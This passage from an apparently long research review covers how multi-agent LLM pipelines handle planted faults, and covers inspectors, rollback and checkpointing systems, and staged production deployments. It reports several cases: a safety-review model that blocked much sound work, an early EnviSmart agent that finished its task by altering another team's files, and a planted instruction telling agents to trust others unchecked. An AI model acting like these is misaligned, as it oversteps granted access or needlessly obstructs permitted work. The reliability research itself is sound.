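In the faulty runs, a program inserts a false intermediate step and a wrong final value into the first stage's message. The experimenters then vary how many later stages can also read the original problem: none, one, two or all three, starting with the stage that receives the faulty message. They measure the damage by retention:

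retention = accuracy with the fault / accuracy of the same pipeline without it

Both accuracies come from pipelines in which the same stages receive the problem, so a retention of 1 means the fault did not reduce accuracy. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 120.

| Model | Strict: no fault | Strict: fault | Retention | All stages see problem: no fault | All stages see problem: fault | Retention |
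|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 68 | 25 | 0.368 | 104 | 72 | 0.692 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83 | 24 | 0.289 | 97 | 69 | 0.711 |
| Phi-4 | 100 | 23 | 0.230 | 99 | 70 | 0.707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 16 | 0.667 | 46 | 44 | 0.957 |

The fault made the first three models lose most of their correct answers, and showing the problem again raised retention to about 0.7. Llama's better figures are weaker evidence, because it solved so few problems without the fault that its drop from 24 to 16 could be chance.

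In a made-up problem, a school has 48,350 pencils and gives 27 to each of its 1,264 pupils, so 14,222 are left. Suppose the planted fault puts the wrong figures in the first message, with 21,488 pencils given away and 26,862 left. In the strict pipeline, the set-up stage has nothing to check these figures against, so it writes 48,350 − 21,488. The next stage correctly computes 26,862, and the last one prints it. If the set-up stage can also read the problem, it can multiply 27 by 1,264, find the error and pass on 48,350 − 34,128. The next two stages can then produce the right answer without correcting anything.

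The same fault did more harm in the last stage than in an early one. When Bu and colleagues planted it in the last stage, Qwen3-14B got only 2 answers right, presumably because no later stage could correct it.

### What brings the answers back

Most of the gain came from the first stage that was given the problem again. On Qwen3-14B, correct answers under the fault rose from 25 to 64 when one stage was given the problem, rose to 72 with two, and stayed at 72 with three. Giving it to one stage added about 60 tokens (the word fragments that models process and produce) to a pipeline that used about 918 per problem. Giving it to a second stage also raised the number of correct answers without a fault from 84 to 104, so a team that cares about correct answers should probably do that too. Bu and colleagues say that the later stages "buy nothing", which is true of retention.

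To test whether the extra text helped because of its content, Bu and colleagues replaced some or all of the problem's words with blanks. With every word blanked, Qwen3-14B solved 23 problems under the fault, about the same as with no extra text. It solved 28 with a quarter of the words visible, 45 with half, 58 with three quarters and 72 with all of them. The other models followed much the same pattern. Phi-4 did far worse with the fully blanked prompts than with the readable ones, even though the blanked prompts were slightly longer.

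Bu and colleagues treat only two comparisons as confirmatory. The first compares runs in which none of the three later stages sees the problem with runs in which all three do. The second compares runs with all words blanked with runs with all words visible. Both came out as expected on all four models. Bu and colleagues do not call the analysis plan preregistered, because they fixed it after the accuracy curves for the first comparison existed. Still, the smallest gain in that comparison was 28 problems, while repeated runs on Qwen3-14B differed by at most 4. Their other results, including those below on inspectors, message histories and single calls, are exploratory.

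The word "decides" in the paper's title is too strong. With the fault planted, Qwen3-14B failed 45 problems regardless of how many stages received the original problem, but a single call without the fault solved 29 of those 45. The false message probably still caused errors in stages that could have corrected it. On Phi-4, replacing that message with an uninformative line raised the score from 70 to 95, which supports discarding suspect work, as a rollback does. The same replacement made no clear difference on Qwen3-14B.

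Tests on other kinds of problem gave similar results. In a grid navigation task, Qwen3-14B made no mistakes without the fault, but its retention reached only 0.225 even when every later stage saw the task, and Phi-4's reached 0.058. Access to the original problem often makes recovery possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Inspectors and message histories

Many designers would respond to such a fault by adding an inspector, an agent that reviews and corrects the other agents' messages. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reported that an inspector recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the errors that faulty agents made. But Bu and colleagues point out that this inspector could read the problem in the chat history. Its success might have come from reviewing the messages or simply from knowing the problem.

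One experiment compared an informed inspector with a blind one, which couldn't see the problem. With the informed inspector, correct answers under the fault rose from 25 to 98 on Qwen3-14B, from 24 to 93 on Qwen3-8B, from 22 to 94 on Phi-4 and from 16 to 50 on Llama. The blind inspector changed no results on either Qwen model, and on Llama correct answers fell to 7.

In pipelines without a fault, the blind inspector also cut Phi-4's correct answers from 99 to 76 and Llama's from 24 to 8, as one would expect from false alarms.

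The informed inspector scored about as well as a single call on three of the models, so it may have been solving the problem again rather than finding the fault. That is fine for a short arithmetic problem, but repeating a long job would fail Rasheed and colleagues' test for auditability, which requires checking to take far less effort than producing.

On Qwen3-14B, giving every stage the full message history raised the number of correct answers from 68 to 94 without the fault, but only from 25 to 26 with it. The history restored details that the handoffs had lost, but it mostly repeated the error, because the first output contained the fault and the later ones built on it. In this experiment, the history did not include the original problem, so the stages had no independent way to check the false value. Common frameworks such as AutoGen pass on the task as well as the messages, so they should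 do better.

### The accuracy cost of splitting

To measure how much accuracy splitting costs, which the *p*ⁿ model does not capture, Bu and colleagues gave the same problems to one direct call, with no stages and no fault. Correct answers out of 120 were:

| Model | One direct call | Four stages, strict | Four stages, full history | Three stages, strict | Four stages, all see problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
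| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 68 | 94 | 102 | 104 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98 | 83 | 82 | 101 | 97 |
| Phi-4 | 93 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | 24 | 30 | 56 | 46 |

The strict four-stage pipeline performed worse than the direct call on three of the four models. It did better on Phi-4, but by a margin small enough to be chance, and none of the other arrangements reliably beat the direct call. On Qwen3-14B, giving every stage the problem eliminated the whole loss, so the handoffs had probably dropped information that later stages needed. On Llama, the same change left a gap, so something else must be part of the cause.

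The three-stage pipeline (understand, solve, answer) had no clear disadvantage without a fault, but it did worse than the four-stage version with one. Qwen3-14B solved 102 problems in three stages without the fault and only 14 with it. A team that tested only runs without the fault would have missed that the three-stage design was more fragile.

In the main result, much of the recovery on Qwen3-14B came from repairing these losses from splitting. Showing the problem to all later stages added 47 correct answers with the fault, but it also added 36 without it. On Phi-4, the same change added 47 with the fault and lost one without it, so the benefit there was specific to the fault.

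The experiment does not compare how the same fault affects staged and monolithic runs, because a monolithic run is a single call with no handoff at which to plant one. The pipelines also had no gates and no way to return to an earlier stage. The results therefore show what happens when nobody catches a fault. They don't test the main benefit claimed for staging, that someone can find the fault in a saved artifact and rerun from there.

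### A second route to the evidence

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted faults in longer tasks, including web administration, software repair and office work. They delayed, dropped, cut short or altered messages between agents in nearly 16,000 runs across 100 tasks. Of the runs with faults, 3.3 per cent succeeded when the agents formed a sequential chain, compared with 53.0 per cent when the agent that gathered the evidence could also send messages directly to the agent that made the decision.

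The second line helped only if it still carried good evidence. When the message handing over the evidence was lost, adding the second line raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points over the chain. When the fault occurred before the two lines separated, the difference was less than one percentage point. Changing the layout recovered 19.3 to 27.0 per cent of failed runs, while changing the model recovered at most 4.5 per cent.

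The size of this advantage partly reflects the experimental design. The second line carried a copy of the message that the experimenters had made before tampering with the original. For some tasks, they also counted a run as failed if the supporting evidence did not arrive, even when the answer was right.

Zhou and colleagues then added a check that rejected bad evidence and fetched it again. When the fault affected only the first handoff, the chain succeeded in all 18 runs, up from none. When the fault also corrupted the replacement, every run still failed, which is another example of the shared blind spots problem. Resending the corrupted evidence did not help either.

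The results also show which faults a team is likely to notice. When part of a message was missing, 76.2 per cent of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign, but when the whole evidence message was missing, every failure gave one. A system therefore tends to carry on after receiving an incomplete message (fail-open) and to stop when the message is lost entirely (fail-stop).

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six arrangements of agents on questions that require facts from several documents. An error in the input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, but an error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4. The other agents probably limited the damage because they still had a correct copy, which fits the findings of Bu and colleagues.

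Yu and colleagues also tried to find the source of a fault, which none of the experiments above attempted. They disabled one agent, then tried to identify it using a statistical model of how errors spread. They identified the right agent in 77 per cent of cases with the model, and in 43 per cent when they only compared each agent's behaviour with normal. In a related test, restoring the instructions of the agent identified with the model raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.31, almost the healthy system's 0.32. But the method needs a healthy run of the same task for comparison, which an office with one wrong accident report does not have.

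### From word problems to long tasks

Stronger models may handle planted faults better than the small ones Bu and colleagues used. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 in several multi-agent systems, including MetaGPT, in which agents with different roles write software in a fixed order. When the experimenters planted false facts in MetaGPT's messages, GPT-5 still solved 45 per cent of the tasks it could otherwise solve, and DeepSeek-V3 still solved 23 per cent of its own. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5 comparing the messages with the original task specification.

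Even so, GPT-5 lost more than half of its successes, and using a stronger model did not always help. In Table-Critic, a system that answers questions about tables, Jia and colleagues planted an instruction to trust other agents without checking. GPT-5 then kept 6 per cent of its successes and DeepSeek-V3 kept 71 per cent, apparently because GPT-5 followed the bad instruction more closely.

Task length is a bigger obstacle to applying the arithmetic results. A word problem fits in a few lines, so showing it again adds little text, and one call can solve it. In the accident job, repeating the question "have accidents fallen?" to the analysis agent would not reveal the missing 90 rows. The agent would need the police records, and there would be little point in dividing the work if every later stage had to process them again. A more practical rule would be to keep the raw records available and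 have the stage after a risky handoff check a few totals against them.

Zhou and colleagues' web administration tasks give some support for this. When a tool result went missing partway through, the agents could sometimes obtain the table again. On one model, 82 of 110 such runs in the layouts without a second line received a later table, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 that received none failed. But a missing result is easier to notice than a plausible wrong one, and an agent that trusts the cleaned accident table has no reason to look at the originals.

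Planting faults also gives little evidence of how often they occur in practice. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) planted wrong record identifiers because capable models rarely made that mistake on their own in its tasks. Not every planted fault takes effect, either. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) planted faults in systems that retrieve documents to answer questions, and judges confirmed a fault at the intended stage in only 345 of 634 runs.

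*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested whether agents could recover from their own errors during long computer tasks across several applications. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the stronger models tested, fully recovered in at most 7.7 per cent of cases. Agents often noticed that something was wrong but left the affected files or settings unchanged, or repaired only some of the consequences. An error's effects became easier to see as it spread. But once the screenshot showing the cause had dropped out of the agent's context, the agent had to infer the cause from its effects.

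## Experiments that return an agent to an earlier state

An agent that notices its own error usually has to repair it through further actions in the same run, and *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* found that even strong models seldom repair everything. Rollback avoids the need for such repairs, and several experiments in 2026 measured how much it helps. In most of them, a checker told the agent that something was wrong, but a team may not get that warning when an error is subtle.

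### What a checkpoint has to hold

An agent's state consists of its context and its environment. The context is the text the model reads before choosing an action, including the instructions, earlier messages and tool results. The environment is whatever the agent's actions can change, such as files, databases and running programs. A checkpoint has to save both at the same moment because much of the context describes the environment.

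Suppose the cleaning agent in the accident job overwrites the raw police file with its cleaned table, and the office then discovers that 90 rows are missing. If the system restores only the file, the agent's context still records a successful cleaning, so the agent may go on to count uncleaned records. If the system restores only the context, the agent starts cleaning again, but the file it reads is still missing the 90 rows, so it could report 890 accidents even if its new script is correct.

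According to *DeltaBox* (2026), the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands return to an earlier state by resetting their files with Git, a program that tracks versions of files, but programs that are already running are not reset. A Python session with the faulty table in memory would keep producing counts from it. *Planarian* (2026) points out that rewinding a conversation does not undo a database update either.

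*Belayer* (2026) describes a system that restores agents after crashes during training. It returns the files, the running programs and the model's context to the same point in the run. It does not blindly repeat the recorded actions, because many have a further effect when repeated, such as adding a second row to a table.

### An agent that can rewind its own run

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, let the agent itself decide to go back. Before each decision by the model, their system saves a checkpoint

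*d*ₜ = (*c*ₜ, *s*ₜ)

where *c*ₜ is the agent's context at step *t* and *s*ₜ is the state of its workspace, the folder in which it works. An agent that sees no way forward can ask for a list of up to 80 earlier checkpoints. Each entry summarises what the model wrote at that point and which tool calls and file changes followed.

The agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note about which ideas turned out to be wrong and which approaches it might try instead. The system restores the context and files to that checkpoint, adds the note and any notes from earlier rewinds, and lets the agent continue. The system uses logged results for tool calls made before the checkpoint instead of running them again.

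Rewinding restores only the workspace folder, with small gaps such as empty directories and most file permissions. It does not undo network requests or changes at an outside service, and the system does not save the state of running programs.

To test the system, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has a hidden, ordered checklist of 5 to 12 requirements, which a program checks whenever the agent submits its work. The agent then receives a description of only the first requirement it has failed. The requirements can interfere with each other. In one task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a software project's history and also recover other developers' work from deleted branches. If it removes the passwords first, it can no longer recover that work. A run ends when the agent has met every requirement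 or has failed the same one in five submissions in a row.

Zhuang and colleagues compared four ways of responding to a failed check. The agent could continue from where it was, restart from the beginning with notes on its earlier failures, use AgentRewind, or continue while a small separate model reviewed every action for safety and could block it. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

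| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2 | 33.7 |
| Restart with notes | 78.0 | 43.1 |
| Continue with safety review | 34.1 | 36.2 |
| AgentRewind | 87.8 | 51.2 |

Restarting with notes achieved more than half of AgentRewind's gain over continuing. Much of the benefit therefore comes from leaving a damaged workspace behind, whichever checkpoint the agent returns to. AgentRewind outperformed restarting by 9.8 percentage points on GPT-5.4 and by 8.1 on the smaller model, where the difference was not statistically significant. The notes may explain part of this advantage, because a program compiled the restart notes from the checker's output, whereas the agent wrote its own rewind notes.

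The safety review nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate. The reviewing model probably blocked a lot of sound work, since the system also treated any reply it couldn't read as a refusal. False alarms can be expected to do this kind of damage when an agent is usually right, because most of the work under review is sound.

One task shows the benefit of returning to a well-chosen checkpoint. The agent had to repair a program library for astronomical images, build a catalogue of images and leave six deliberately damaged test files untouched. GPT-5.4 mini ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. When it continued from there, it made new damaged files, but they did not match the originals, and it finished with nine of the ten requirements met. Restarting brought back the original files but discarded the completed repair each time, and none of the 26 restarts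 met all ten requirements. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake but returned to the point just before it built the catalogue, kept the repair and completed the task.

Zhuang and colleagues also tried restoring only part of the checkpoint. With GPT-5.4, the success rate was 65.9 per cent when the system restored only the files and 43.9 per cent when it restored only the context, compared with 62.2 per cent for an agent that never went back. When only the context is restored, the agent no longer remembers the changes it made to the files but still has to work with them. Leaving out the note also lowered the success rate, to 51.2 per cent, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

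The gains may be smaller on other tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks from another group, GPT-5.4 completed 78.7 per cent by continuing, 70.8 per cent by restarting and 83.1 per cent with AgentRewind, which is about four more tasks than by continuing. MettleBench contains many operations that ordinary tools cannot reverse, so a rollback system has more opportunities to help there. Zhuang and colleagues argue that such operations are routine in engineering. Every MettleBench task can also be solved without rollback.

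Rewinding also left most hard cases unsolved. In a separate test, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure and continued each one from the same state, both with and without rewinding. The agent completed 15 of the tasks with rewinding and 4 without it.

### Going back to the stage that caused the fault

AgentRewind saves a checkpoint before every decision and has no stages. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with stages, called blocks. The system prepares a computer to run an unfamiliar software project by installing the right programming languages, libraries and test tools.

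HerAgent inspects the project and divides the work into blocks by function, such as system software, language versions, project libraries and test tools. For each block, the model writes a script and a check. If both succeed, HerAgent saves a checkpoint of the whole container, the isolated software environment in which it works.

If a block fails, HerAgent tries a fix in the live container. When a fix works, it writes the change into the block's script, returns to the previous checkpoint and runs the amended script. It accepts the repair only if this second run succeeds. After the last block, it runs the complete sequence again in a clean container. This exposes repairs that worked only because of something left over from an earlier attempt, such as a setting the agent changed manually.

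Repairing the failed block doesn't help if the fault began earlier. Li and colleagues give the example of DataHub, a project with a web interface. An agent successfully installs version 17 of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. But this version no longer supports an old method that the web interface needs, and the failure appears only seven commands later, when the agent tries to start the interface. Undoing the last command would leave the wrong version in place, and starting again would discard the sound installations made earlier.

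For such cases, HerAgent gives the model the failing command and the scripts and logs of the earlier blocks, and prompts it to identify the block that probably caused the failure. HerAgent then returns to the checkpoint before that block, repairs the block and reruns everything after it. In a recorded run on Cassandra, a database program, the fifth block failed. The model traced the failure to the third block, which had installed an unsuitable version of a Python library. HerAgent replaced the library, reran the fourth and fifth blocks and went on to the sixth.

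This search for an earlier fault was rare, occurring in only 20 cases across four benchmarks, 14 of which ended in success. Li and colleagues did not rerun those cases without the search, so the results are encouraging but provide little evidence of how reliably a model can identify the faulty stage.

The overall results, as percentages of projects set up successfully, were:

| Benchmark | Earlier system | HerAgent, same model | HerAgent, GPT-5.4 |
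|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent-Bench | 66.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Repo2Run-Bench | 86.0 | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| SetupBench | 46.3 | 70.4 | 90.7 |
| Installamatic-Bench | 52.0 | 85.0 | 92.5 |

HerAgent's figures count a project as successful if any of three runs succeeded. The earlier system had ten attempts on Installamatic-Bench, which makes HerAgent's large gain there more impressive. The gain on SetupBench is harder to judge because Li and colleagues do not state how many attempts produced the earlier system's 46.3 per cent. HerAgent's three separate runs with the same model succeeded on 48.1, 63.0 and 64.8 per cent of projects. HerAgent also cost much less on SetupBench, at $0.12 per project against $2.20.

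Li and colleagues then made one change at a time to HerAgent's design, using GPT-5.4 on the 54 SetupBench projects. These tests come closer to comparing staged with undivided work than the planted-fault experiments did. When the model wrote the whole setup as one script and rewrote all of it after a failure, 46.3 per cent of projects succeeded. When HerAgent cut the script mechanically into eight pieces, each with its own check, checkpoint and repairs, 48.1 per cent succeeded. With blocks divided by function, 90.7 per cent succeeded.

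Dividing the work therefore gained almost nothing unless the stage boundaries were well placed. This supports AWS's advice to end a stage where the completed work has value on its own. Working one command at a time and writing repairs back into the script reached 77.8 per cent, much better than badly placed stages. The worst result, 25.9 per cent, came from repairing the live container without writing the repairs into the scripts. With that design, the live containers passed HerAgent's own checks for 67 per cent of projects, but setups rebuilt from the saved scripts passed them for only 37 per cent.

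### Deciding when to go back and how far

An agent confused about its task may be a poor judge of when to abandon an approach. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore allow the agent only to request a rollback. A reviewer, the same model with different instructions, decides whether to grant it. The reviewer also inspects the run on its own schedule. After each review that lets the agent continue, it rates the run's urgency ρ between 0 and 1. The next review follows after 4 + 4(1 − ρ) steps, which is four steps at the highest urgency and eight at the lowest.

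If the reviewer decides to go back, a selector first narrows the search to the part of the run where the error probably arose. It then picks the latest checkpoint in that part where the cause of the failure is absent, because a later checkpoint preserves more sound work. The system also keeps a memory outside the checkpoints. This memory records how the environment behaves, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. It leaves out claims about the present, such as what the agent is holding, because a rollback can make them false.

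Yu and colleagues tested this on household tasks in a text-based world, simulated science experiments and questions that require web searches and file handling. Adding it to models that had no recovery method raised average success from 39.2 to 47.0 per cent with Qwen3-14B, from 62.9 to 69.4 per cent with DeepSeek-V3 and from 71.9 to 76.5 per cent with Qwen3.8-27B. Rolling back more often did not help. With DeepSeek-V3, an older method called GA-Rollback made about three rollbacks per science task, compared with about one for the new system, but its average success across the three benchmarks was 47.7 per cent, lower than the 62.9 per cent without any recovery.

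The choice of checkpoint mattered most with the strongest model. On the science tasks, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 75.6 per cent of the time when it kept its notes but never went back. Returning to the beginning lowered the success rate to 71.6 per cent, and choosing a checkpoint in a single step lowered it to 72.0 per cent, while choosing in two steps raised it to 79.7 per cent. With the much weaker Qwen3-14B, the success rates for all four arrangements were within three percentage points of each other.

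A wrong diagnosis can remain in an agent's memory after a rollback. In one household task, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It first picked up a hand towel, and because it could hold only one object, it couldn't pick up the cloth. Each attempt returned only the message "Nothing happens." The reviewer blamed the sink and the cloth, so the early rollbacks returned to points where the agent still held the towel. The fourth rollback returned to the beginning, when the agent's hand was empty. But the memory now listed the cloth as something the agent could not pick up, and the agent took the towel again. It ran out of steps after nine rollbacks.

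### From diagnosis to repair

A saved record can also help the next attempt without a rollback. *Debugging the Debuggers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PROBE, a system that diagnoses a failed run from its logs, tool results and other measurements. Each diagnosis has to start from a specific failure that the record supports, such as a failed test or a repeated error. PROBE turns the diagnosis into advice only if it can specify what to revisit, what to do there, how to verify the result and when to stop.

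In one case, a cloud service could not reach another because its configuration had the wrong port, and the agent had submitted its work without testing the connection. PROBE advised comparing the two port numbers, correcting the mismatch, testing the connection and submitting only once it worked.

Zhao and colleagues gave an agent one more attempt at each of 257 failed runs from software repair, office workflows and cloud operations. The agent succeeded in 6 cases when it received only the evaluator's feedback, 24 when it received a general summary of the trace from either of two existing monitoring tools, and 56 with PROBE. PROBE identified the same main cause as two engineers in 168 cases (65 per cent), but only 22 per cent of the runs recovered.

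The gap between correct diagnoses and recoveries was especially wide in the 83 runs where the agent had not properly checked its results. PROBE identified that cause in 81 of them, but only 21 recovered. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an accurate diagnosis is necessary for recovery but not sufficient. It is clearly not sufficient, but calling it necessary is too strong. Of the 35 runs that went wrong around the submission of the work, 15 recovered although PROBE had correctly diagnosed only 12, so at least three recovered without a correct diagnosis. A diagnosis also counted as correct if PROBE chose the right one of six broad causes, which doesn't show that it found the step where the error began.

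### When nothing reports the error

All these systems need a signal to start recovery. On MettleBench, the checker described the first failed requirement in words, and Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on such outside checks to recognise a stalled run. HerAgent reacts to a failed command or block check. PROBE's experiments began only after an evaluator had declared a run a failure. None of these signals would have appeared in the accident job, where every gate passed, so an agent with a rollback tool would have had no reason to use it.

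HerAgent's own checks also passed some faulty setups. In the SetupBench experiment with GPT-5.4, 52 of the 54 projects passed every block check and the final run in a clean container, but the benchmark's separate test rejected three of those 52. With the eight mechanical pieces, it rejected 11 of the 37 that had passed.

The scheduled reviews in Yu and colleagues' system come closest to replacing an outside report. In one run, the agent kept trying to open a spreadsheet with software that wasn't installed and never asked to go back. A scheduled review stopped it, and after the rollback it extracted the text in a simpler way. It is less certain that scheduled reviews help in general. On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, the success rate was 73.4 per cent when only the agent could trigger a review. Adding reviews at variable intervals raised it to 76.8 per cent, but adding them at fixed intervals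 lowered it to 69.0 per cent. The reviewer also receives counts of repeated actions and actions without effect, which reveal when an agent is stuck, but an agent that drops 90 rows without reporting it and moves on to the next stage shows neither sign.

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) measured what agents do after errors that nobody reports. They collected 129 errors that agents had made on their own, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, which returns a success message. They then restored the state just after each error and let 12 models continue from it. The models worked either without help or with a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a plan for dealing with it. The best model fully recovered in 16 per cent of cases without help and in 27 per cent with the plan.

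In one of the three test environments, telling agents that there was an error, or where it was, changed almost nothing, while giving them the plan raised the number of corrected errors from 10 to 70 in 228 runs. Those runs all involved errors that Dokme and colleagues had shown to be fixable. Some of the other errors had no possible fix, which lowers the overall recovery rates. The experiment offered no rollback, so agents had to make repairs with their ordinary tools, and the results do not show how well AgentRewind would have done from the same states.

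These experiments show how easily an error can escape a check on the final result. In a test environment that simulates everyday apps, the agent went on to complete its task in 84 runs but left the original error in place in 40 of them. In some of those 40, a duplicate payment remained. A checker that looked only at whether the task was complete would have given the agent no reason to go back.

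## Case reports from staged systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the faults or built the tasks, so they knew what a correct result looked like, which people who run working systems usually don't. Some of these operators have published accounts of staged systems doing real work, describing which errors came up, which gates stopped them and how the repair went. The systems' own developers wrote these accounts, so the accounts should be read with some care.

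### How EnviSmart divides the work

Staff at Florida International University use EnviSmart to prepare environmental data and publish them on several outside platforms. A published dataset receives a DOI, a permanent identifier that other researchers cite, so a mistake is hard to withdraw. *Exploring Robust Multi-Agent Workflows for Environmental Data Management* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early production work, agents often kept running after something had gone wrong. A service returned a correctly formatted description of the wrong dataset. One agent kept misreading the same hierarchy in new sessions even after staff had corrected the error, and another completed its task by changing files that belonged to a different team.

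Their remedy was to separate the ability to do a task from the authority to publish the result. EnviSmart has four kinds of agent:

| Role | Task | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Finds files, extracts descriptions and transforms data in a working folder | Cannot publish |
| Validator | Runs fixed checks written as ordinary Python functions | Can read artifacts but not change them |
| Publication | Writes to the outside platforms | Acts only after the checks pass and any required human approval is on record |
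| Orchestrator | Tracks progress and routes handoffs | Cannot publish and has no broad access to the data |

Server access follows the same principle. The agent that prepares data and the agent that publishes it work on separate servers, and neither can access the other's server. An agent might ignore a prompt that tells it not to publish, but a missing permission is harder to bypass. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, by contrast, the orchestrator could ignore the rule to stop work.

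Every handoff in EnviSmart has four steps. In the *prepare* step, the sending agent packages its output with a record of where the data came from. In the *validate* step, the receiving agent or a separate validator checks the package. In the *approve* step, the system records the result and, if a check failed, blocks the handoff and escalates the problem. In the *commit* step, the approved package becomes the next stage's input. Anything without approval goes into quarantine.

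EnviSmart also has rules about how agents may do the work. For example, if file names don't match the descriptions of the data, an agent must obtain an authoritative list of matches before it continues. Otherwise, the agent might guess which description belongs to which file, and a wrong guess could easily pass a format check.

The system stores agents' messages, approvals, audit results, model calls and the history of each dataset in a database. Staff can query it in SQL to find out which operations ran on a dataset, which agent ran them, when, and whether the output passed, so an auditor with a question about one dataset doesn't have to read the whole log. The database is organised by dataset and operation rather than by claim, which suits data publishing better than research reports.

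### Incident ISS-004

Guan and colleagues use the formula for layered checks, (1 − *q*)ᵏ, only as an illustration and base their argument on incidents from the audit record. The main incident happened while EnviSmart was publishing SF2Bench, a flood dataset with 39 years of measurements from 2,452 monitoring stations.

A worker agent converting the stations' coordinates to GeoJSON, a common format for map data, read them from the wrong fields. The error affected all 2,452 stations. The files were valid GeoJSON and the agent did not notice the mistake, but on a map the stations were clustered in implausible positions.

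An audit before publication detected the problem in about ten minutes, logged it as ISS-004 and blocked publication. The producing agent then traced the fault to the coordinate fields and regenerated five files using the correct fields. Before approving the files, the publishing agent independently checked the coordinate ranges in five map layers. The incident took 80 minutes, and no user saw the wrong positions.

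In this incident, EnviSmart detected the error, found its source and undid its effects. Undoing them was easy because nothing had left the workspace. Otherwise, the team would have had to correct copies of the files on outside platforms and tell anyone who had already used them. Finding the source was probably fairly easy too, since every station's coordinates were wrong and only a few operations handle coordinates.

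ISS-004 was also easier to notice than the missing accidents. Its files were well formed, but anyone who looked at the map could see it was implausible. Guan and colleagues describe a validator that checks whether the coordinates of Florida datasets lie between 24.5 and 31.0 degrees north and between 79.5 and 87.5 degrees west. That box spans about 720 kilometres from north to south, so a conversion error that moved every station by one kilometre would pass unless a station lay near the edge. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that fixed validators cover only what a program can decide, and that an expert or a supervised model must still judge whether data make sense.

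### The same model as producer and auditor

Guan and colleagues count four errors that the producing agents missed in their own output. An auditing agent caught all four, although it used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They conclude that separating the roles improves detection even when the model stays the same.

Four errors are very few, and much of the contrast may come from how they were counted. Guan and colleagues don't list the four individually. If the team knew of these errors only because the audit found them, the auditor was bound to score four out of four. The count would then leave out any error that both roles missed and any that a producing agent fixed before handing over its work.

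The auditor also had instructions about what to check at each boundary, and these may have mattered more than its separate role. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had a model review 30 artifacts with 150 planted errors, either in the session that had produced the artifact or in a fresh session where it saw only the artifact. The F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right, was 27.1 per cent in the original session and 28.6 per cent in the fresh one, a difference small enough to be chance. Bu and colleagues' inspectors did much better when they could read the original problem. A designer who copies EnviSmart should therefore probably put more effort into what the auditor knows than into giving it a separate session.

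### Why the two deployments are hard to compare

Guan and colleagues compare the SF2Bench deployment with an earlier one, in which a single agent processed 849 geographic datasets from the university's GIS Center. That job took several weeks and involved a developer and two collaborators, who reviewed the output of nearly every step. SF2Bench took one researcher about two days, with review only at the handoffs. Guan and colleagues say the comparison was not controlled, but they attribute the differences to role separation and checks at boundaries.

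Other differences between the deployments could explain much of the gain. The GIS Center's archive mixed aerial photographs, map layers, sensor readings and field surveys, whereas SF2Bench consists of station records, which are probably much more alike. The second deployment also benefited from the first, because it reused the earlier project's rules, background knowledge or procedures at least ten times.

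The early system's store of rules and procedures was also faulty. It had 16 references to nonexistent rules and was missing about 20 other links, so agents could not use it reliably and improvised searches instead. A single agent with a repaired store and the earlier project's procedures might also have finished SF2Bench quickly. The comparison includes no error rates, so it is weak evidence that the later system was more reliable.

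### Brieflow-auto: turning failures into fixes

When ISS-004 came up, the producing agent could repair its own files. But sending work back doesn't help if the fault is in a program that every run uses, because the next run will repeat it. *Harness-Driven Agentic Operation of Optical Pooled Screen Analysis* (Di Bernardo, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that deals with such faults.

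The program Brieflow analyses experiments in which biologists alter different genes in a large pool of cells and photograph the cells under a microscope. Each cell carries a genetic barcode that identifies its altered gene. An analysis can involve terabytes of images and take several days. Brieflow splits it into seven modules, from preparing the images to grouping genes with similar effects.

Brieflow-auto lets a coding agent operate this pipeline. For each module, the agent chooses the settings, and a script checks them against the pipeline's requirements within seconds, before the start of a job that may run for hours. Another script monitors the job. If it runs out of memory, for instance, the script raises the limit and resumes it. A final check compares the results with fixed quality thresholds. An unfamiliar failure or a failed quality check stops the run until someone reviews it.

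In Di Bernardo and colleagues' pipeline, the agent may not edit the code, change the thresholds or retry an unfamiliar failure during a run. They found that runs failed mainly because the agent lost track of what it had already done, rather than because it lacked instructions, so they use scripts to decide whether a module is complete and whether a job may resume.

If the agent finds a defect in Brieflow itself, it files a report with the evidence and a proposed fix. Brieflow's maintainers review the fix and release it in a new version, so later experiments benefit too. Di Bernardo and colleagues tried this on a drug experiment from another laboratory, which Brieflow was not designed to handle. The first module stopped because it could not read the microscope's files. After that was fixed, the run failed one stage later because a table was empty, and then because the wells, the small compartments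 that hold the cells, had unfamiliar names.

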